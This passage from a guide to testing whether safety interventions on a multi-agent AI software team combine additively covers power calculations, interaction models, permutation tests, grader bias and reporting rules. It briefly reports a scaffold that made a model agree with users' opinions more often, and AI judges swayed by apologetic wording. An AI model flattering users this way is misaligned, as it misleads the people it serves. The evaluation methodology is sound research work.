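The interventions pass only if both conditions hold, meaning the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. Doing two tests requires no correction, because both must succeed. If the true interaction is as large as m, the chance of wrongly passing is at most 5%.

If the true interaction is zero, the estimate is equally likely to miss on either side. For 80% power, the tester can allow a 10% chance of missing on each, which requires

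m = (1.645 + 1.28) × standard error = 2.93 × 4s/√N

With a margin of 0.25s, that gives N = (2.93 × 4 / 0.25)² ≈ 2,200 runs. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes 2,010 runs, so a tester with too few runs to detect one also has too few to rule it out.

Planning for a true interaction of exactly zero is also optimistic. If the interaction is 0.1s, showing that it is inside the margin takes about 4,400 runs. If it is 0.125s, half the margin, this takes about 6,330 runs. If it is exactly at the margin, adding runs won't help, because the test is designed to fail 95% of the time in that case.

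An interaction test measured in percentage points can need thousands of runs. If a team's violation rate is 40% with neither intervention, 30% with either one alone and 20% with both, the effects add exactly. Showing this to within 10 points takes about 2,800 runs, and to within 5 points about 11,200. Blocking by task multiplies both figures by 1 − ρ, which may make the smaller test feasible for many developers. A wider margin also reduces the number of runs, but a margin chosen to fit the budget may be too wide to be useful. Each intervention in this example removes only 10 points, so a margin of 10 would allow one of them to lose its whole effect when the two are combined.

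A developer who only wants to know whether the fully treated team is safe enough to release needs far fewer runs than an interaction test requires. If the limit is a 5% violation rate, 59 independent runs without a violation are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A team with a true violation rate of 1% would have only about a 55% chance of passing, so the developer may want to plan more runs and allow a few violations.

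## Analysing the runs and deciding whether the interventions compose

Before analysing interactions, the tester should check that each intervention changed its own agent during the team's runs. For the software team, this means comparing how often plans list security requirements with and without the planner's prompt, how often first drafts have a security hole with and without the coder's adapter, and how often the reviewer approves flawed drafts with and without steering. If the planner ignored its prompt in some runs, the tester should still keep those runs in their assigned cell. Dropping them would mostly remove tasks on which the prompt is easy to ignore, so the cells would no longer cover similar tasks. Clinical researchers call this rule intention to treat. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) follows it when testing six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside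 "scaffolds", the software that surrounds a model when it works as an agent.

The next step is to plot the violation rate of every cell with its interval. If the horizontal axis shows the planner's prompt off and on, with one line for each setting of the other two agents, parallel lines mean that the prompt's effect in percentage points doesn't depend on those settings. If one line rises and another falls, the prompt's effect may reverse depending on the other agents' settings. For an outcome such as the number of holes per program, plotting every run as a dot helps because an average of two holes can come from a team that always leaves two, or from one that leaves none in half its runs and four in the rest.

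### Linear and logistic models

After the plots, the tester fits the model named in the plan, with one row of data per run. For two interventions, let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the first and second agents have theirs and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the run breaks the rule. The linear model is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + error

and b₁₂ is the difference in differences in probability. The noise in a yes-or-no outcome varies with its rate, so the standard errors have to allow for different variances in different cells, and for clustering if several runs share a task.

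The logistic model describes the log-odds of a violation instead, where p is its probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

The product term β₁₂ measures the interaction on the odds-ratio scale, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. To get the interaction in probabilities, the tester converts the model's prediction for each cell back into a probability with F(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and then takes the difference in differences:

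F(β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂) − F(β₀ + β₁) − F(β₀ + β₂) + F(β₀)

The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose the violation rate is 40% with neither intervention, 20% with either one alone and 7% with both. The product term is then −0.22, so the odds of a violation fall further than the log-odds forecast. But the difference in differences is 7 − 20 − 20 + 40 = +7 points, so the rate falls less than the additive forecast.

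Setting β₁₂ to zero in this example gives a prediction of 8.6% with both interventions and an interaction of +8.6 points. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" because it comes only from the shape of the logistic curve. The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when that probability is near 0% or 100%. The product term contributes the other −1.6 points. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, warn that the interaction in probabilities can differ from β₁₂ in both sign and statistical significance.

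A third intervention can make a product term misleading in another way. If the model includes a triple product, the planner–coder term applies only when the reviewer is unsteered. In *Partial effects in probit and logit models*, Cornelißen and Sonderhof analyse simulated data on whether 2,000 people have or seek work, using a curve much like the logistic one. The product term for being a woman and having a degree is −0.35 and not significant (p = 0.28), while the interaction in probabilities is +14 points (p = 0.002). The results differ partly because of the curve and partly because the model has a triple product with having children. The −0.35 therefore applies only to people without children, whereas the 14 points apply to a person with average values on everything. Even in a linear model of the same data, the interaction is −3 points without children and +16 with them. In the software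 team, the tester can get the average interaction by predicting all eight cells and averaging the difference in differences over the reviewer's two settings.

If a model contains every product term and nothing else, its predictions equal the raw cell rates, so the linear and logistic models give the same interaction in percentage points. The logistic model becomes useful when the tester adds other terms, such as one for each task. The tester then predicts every task's probability in every cell, averages over the tasks and takes the difference in differences of the averages. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks with replacement a few thousand times gives the interval. Gringras used 2,000 resamples of the benchmark questions.

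### Differences between tasks

Including a term for each task accounts for differences in difficulty but still assumes that the interaction is the same for every task. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, a newer Claude model nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and organisations on two kinds of task but left it unchanged on a third, so no pooled estimate could have described all three. A tester who plans to use the team on several kinds of task should let the interaction vary by kind and report its value for each.

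This requires enough tasks of each kind. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), an experiment on the interfaces through which agents use tools, had only eight groups of related tasks in its interaction analysis. The researchers used that analysis to interpret their results but didn't treat it as a confirmed finding. That was sensible, because with so few groups a single odd one can move the estimate a long way.

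### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids assuming a normal distribution, but shuffling the cell labels of all the runs tests whether the interventions have any effect, not whether they interact. It can therefore give a tiny p-value even when their effects add perfectly. PRIMER-e's *Methods of permutations*, a guide to statistical software, explains that, with one exception, there is no exact permutation test for an interaction, but there are good approximate ones.

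One approximation is to fit the model without the product term, shuffle the residuals among the runs, and recalculate the interaction each time. Cells with rates near 50% are noisier than cells near 10%, so the tester should divide each interaction by its standard error before comparing them, as *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) recommends for average effects in factorial experiments. Another method avoids this approximation by making matching exchanges of runs at both settings of the other factor, so that the main effects cancel. According to *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA* (2013), that method was designed for cells of equal size and extends to only some unequal designs. If every task runs once in each cell, the tester can use a simpler method than either, which is to calculate a difference in differences for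 each task and flip the signs.

### Many pairs

Ten interventions form 45 pairs. If none of them interact, separate tests at the 5% level will still produce about two false alarms on average. The Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With k tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Callability Is Not Operability* applies this correction to its seven main comparisons as a group.

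A tester who claims that all 45 pairs compose doesn't need to correct the equivalence tests for multiple comparisons, because every test has to pass. The tester does need to correct for them when running all 45 tests and then listing the pairs that passed, because each pair could have passed by luck.

### One result per cell

When each cell has only one result, perhaps because each needs its own long training run, the tester can't measure noise directly. NIST's *Half-normal probability plot* describes a graphical solution. The tester sorts the contrasts by absolute size and plots them against the sizes expected from noise alone. Contrasts that are only noise fall roughly on a straight line through the origin, and real effects lie far from it.

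Grömping (2015), in *Augmented Half Normal Effects Plots*, sets out the usual numerical companion, Lenth's method. It estimates the standard error (PSE) from the contrasts themselves in two steps:

s₀ = 1.5 × median size of all the contrasts

PSE = 1.5 × median size of the contrasts smaller than 2.5s₀

The seven contrasts in the three-role example had sizes of 7.5, 4.5, 21.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5 points. Their median is 3.5, so s₀ is 5.25, and the second step leaves out only the 21.5. The median of the rest is 3, which gives a PSE of 4.5. Lenth's threshold for seven contrasts is 3.76 times the PSE, or 17 points, and only the reviewer's steering exceeds it. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of a contrast is 3.1 points, so the planner's 7.5 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero and is probably real too.

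The method relies on most effects being close to zero, which wasn't true in Sengupta's experiment. Repeating the cells is better, but only if each repeat varies everything that can vary. Grömping recalls an industrial experiment in which engineers assumed one source of variation was negligible and didn't reset it between repeats. That variation turned out to be very large, and the experiment gave no useful results. A tester who runs the reviewer ten times on one saved draft makes the same mistake, because the repeats leave out the variation between drafts.

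### The verdict on the three-role team

Suppose the rates in the three-role example came from 100 independent runs per cell. The fully treated team broke the rule in 14% of runs. If A is the planner's prompt, B the coder's adapter, C the reviewer's steering vector and p₀ the untreated rate, the additive forecast is

pA + pB + pC − 2p₀ = 36 + 40 + 20 − 96 = 0%

The gap between result and forecast is 14 points. A rate p from n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the untreated rate enters the forecast twice, which multiplies its variance by four:

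standard error = √[(0.120 + 0.230 + 0.240 + 0.160 + 4 × 0.250) / 100] = 0.132

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −12 to 40 points, so the data are consistent with both exact additivity and a shortfall larger than the team's whole improvement. Detecting a 14-point gap with 80% power takes about 700 runs per cell, calculated as (2.80/0.14)² × 1.75.

The untreated cell produces 57% of the variance, so extra runs help most there. Another 100 untreated runs would lower the standard error from 13.2 to 11.2 points, while 100 more with only the planner's prompt would lower it to 12.8. The best split gives each cell runs in proportion to its weight in the formula times its standard deviation. The untreated cell then gets 37% of the runs in the five cells, and the total needed for 80% power falls from 3,500 to about 2,950. *Optimal allocation of sample size for randomization-based inference from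 2^K factorial designs* (2023) notes that recent research on factorial experiments has mostly dealt with analysis and neglected how to allocate the sample. Extra untreated runs improve the estimates of pairwise interactions less, because those estimates give every cell the same weight.

The next table shows the pairwise interactions, averaged over the third agent's settings. The last two columns show what 700 runs per cell would give if the rates stayed the same.

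| Pair | Interaction | 95% interval, 100 runs per cell | 90% interval, 700 runs per cell | p-value, 700 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner and coder** | +1 | −11 to 13 | −2.8 to 4.8 | 0.67 |
| **Planner and reviewer** | +7 | −5 to 19 | 3.2 to 10.8 | 0.002 |
| **Coder and reviewer** | +5 | −7 to 17 | 1.2 to 8.8 | 0.030 |

With 100 runs per cell, the results don't determine whether any of the three pairs of interventions composes. With 700 runs per cell, the planner and coder interventions compose within the equivalence margin of 5 points. The planner and reviewer interventions have a weaker combined effect than forecast, since the p-value of 0.002 is below Holm's first threshold of 0.017. The coder and reviewer pair remains undetermined because its p-value of 0.030 is above the second threshold of 0.025 and its interval extends past 5 points.

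The 100 runs per cell are still enough for some decisions. The full team's rate is 34 points below the untreated team's, with an interval from 22 to 46 points. The full team's own rate is probably between 8% and 22%, so a developer whose limit is 25% could release this team without knowing whether the effects add.

### Five verdicts

In this table, the gap is the observed violation rate minus the additive forecast, and m is the equivalence margin. For a pair, the gap is the difference in differences.

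| Verdict | Evidence | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| **Composes within the margin** | The 90% interval for the gap lies between −m and m | Approve the combination for the tested setting if it also meets the acceptance limit |
| **Weaker than forecast but acceptable** | The 95% interval lies above zero, and the full team meets the limit | Release it, then remove each intervention in turn to see which are still worth their cost |
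| **Stronger than forecast** | The 95% interval lies below zero | Repeat the result on fresh runs, and test the team with each intervention missing before relying on it |
| **Reversed** | An intervention lowers the rate in one setting of the other agents and raises it in another, and both intervals exclude zero after correction | Don't use it in the harmful setting, and read the transcripts to find the cause |
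| **Undetermined** | None of the above | Add runs, or decide from the acceptance limit alone |

The tester should look for reversals first, because a small one can fit inside the margin. The tester should then compare the gap with the margin, since a gap can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In Gringras's pooled results, a scaffold that lets a model alternate between reasoning and calling tools lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was significantly different from zero but within the 2-point margin set in advance. A team of agents that misses the acceptance limit isn't ready for release, even if its interventions are judged to compose.

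Pairwise interactions can cancel in the full team, so a developer who wants to mix interventions freely also needs the first verdict for every pair.

### False verdicts

An additive forecast of 0%, like the one for the three-role team, can make interventions look redundant because the observed rate can't be lower than 0%. The team's observed rate was 1.12 times the multiplied forecast, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.6. This result is also inconclusive, but it gives no particular reason to suspect that the interventions clash.

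An intervention may also wear off during a run. Zheng and colleagues cite work in which instructions faded over the course of a conversation. Suppose the coder had a security prompt instead of an adapter. A stricter reviewer sends back more drafts, which lengthens the conversation, and by the third round the prompt has little effect. The team does lose the prompt's benefit, but the cause is the length of the conversation, and repeating the prompt every round might fix it. This explanation fits if the prompt works in the first round in every cell and stops working only in long runs.

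Automatic graders can mistake cautious wording for safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language-model judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, one judge strongly preferred the version without the apology, and another was nearly unaffected. An apology had less effect when the judges compared answers from two different models, moving the win rate by at most 15 points. Newer judges may do better, but among those tested, high agreement with human raters didn't guarantee resistance to this bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) raises a similar concern about refusals, which often have a different format from other answers.

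This bias can look like redundancy. If the planner's prompt and the coder's adapter both add reassuring comments to the code, the first raises the grader's score and the second adds little more. The tester can paste the same comments into untreated programs and grade them again. If the scores improve, the grader is responding to the comments. Human ratings also help. Shen and colleagues told their raters to judge what a proposal would do if a company carried it out, however it was phrased. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents scored 0.34 higher than organisations with the human raters and 0.43 higher with the automatic grader, so wording may explain some of the grader's gap but probably not most of it.

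Missing runs can create or hide an interaction. Suppose 30 of the full team's 100 runs end in a refusal or a crash, and 7 of the other 70 programs have a hole. The rate looks like 10%, but it could have been anywhere from 7% to 37% if all the runs had finished. The tester should count the missing runs in every cell and calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Gringras excluded 625 empty answers, 519 of which had reached the limit on output length. Long team conversations could easily reach such a limit more often in some cells than in others. An agent can also drop out while the run continues, as happened in Shen and colleagues' organisations when some agents refused to take part. The tester can detect this by counting each agent's messages.

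Scoring code can be wrong too. A faulty text-matching rule gave Gringras a false 48-point gap, and reading the raw answers beside their scores exposed the error. The same check is worth doing on a sample of runs from each cell that a verdict depends on.

Testers who choose between an additive and a multiplicative scale after seeing the results can often determine the verdict. Katsoulis and Bamia prove that when the effects of risk factors multiply, their combined effect always exceeds the additive forecast. The same algebra applies to two interventions that both lower a rate, so the multiplicative forecast of that rate is always higher than the additive one. If the measured rate falls between the two, the combined effect is weaker than the additive forecast and stronger than the multiplicative one. Other analysis choices can also change the verdict. In Gringras's main analysis, adding a critic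 agent lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, but 74% of 384 exploratory analyses found a significant improvement. A verdict is suspect if it rests on one scale and one analysis, with no dated analysis plan.

### New tasks, models, languages and group sizes

A verdict on whether interventions compose applies only to the conditions tested. To check it in a new setting, the tester can write down the expected direction of the interaction and what would count as failure, then run the four cells of a 2 × 2 experiment there. Zhu and colleagues did this for new pairs of adapters, and required at least 75% of comparisons to go in the predicted direction. The result to report is how much the interaction changed between settings. The difference between two equally precise estimates has a standard error 1.4 times that of either, so detecting a change as large as the original interaction takes twice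 as many runs in each setting as detecting the interaction itself.

A pair chosen because it clashed most in a catalogue will usually clash less when rerun, since part of its first result was luck. Fadel and colleagues guard against this by classifying each run using the results from the other random seeds. They also count the settings in which an effect has the same sign in all three seeds, which happens by chance a quarter of the time.

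Each new model needs its own results, because an average across models can hide opposite effects. On one of Gringras's benchmarks, a scaffold that splits a question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points, by making it agree with the user's opinions more often, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Zheng and colleagues found a more consistent effect, with discussion increasing the average change in questionnaire answers in all five of their additional models (one-sided p = 1/32, or about 0.03). But each model had only three runs per condition in each scenario, so this is evidence of the effect's direction, not of its size.

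Languages and group sizes need the same treatment, since Fukui's prompt had opposite effects in English and Japanese, and changing the group size reversed some of Flint and colleagues' results. The messages should also have the format the team will use in practice, because a familiar template can hide interference. Gringras found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open versions of the same question, though the two formats were also scored differently. The question-splitting scaffold usually removed the answer options before the agents working on the parts saw the question. An intervention on a planner could change the other agents' task in the same way, so the tester should read what each agent received in every cell.

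### What a report has to disclose

Other people can check a verdict only if the report gives them:

- the full prompts, the steering layers and strengths, the adapters' training data, and the model version that answered in each run
- the tasks, the group size, the number of runs in every cell, and which runs shared a task or seed
- the outcome, scale, margin, acceptance limit and main analysis, with the date on which the tester fixed them
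- the raw rate in every cell, so that readers can use another scale
- every interaction as a full difference in differences with its interval, significant or not
- the number of pairs and outcomes tested, and the correction for them
- refusals, crashes and exclusions, cell by cell
- the checks on the grader, and any tested model that also graded answers or helped to write the software (Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6 did both)
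- every departure from the plan, with the reason, such as Gringras's exclusion of 2,000 answers that had come from the wrong Gemini model
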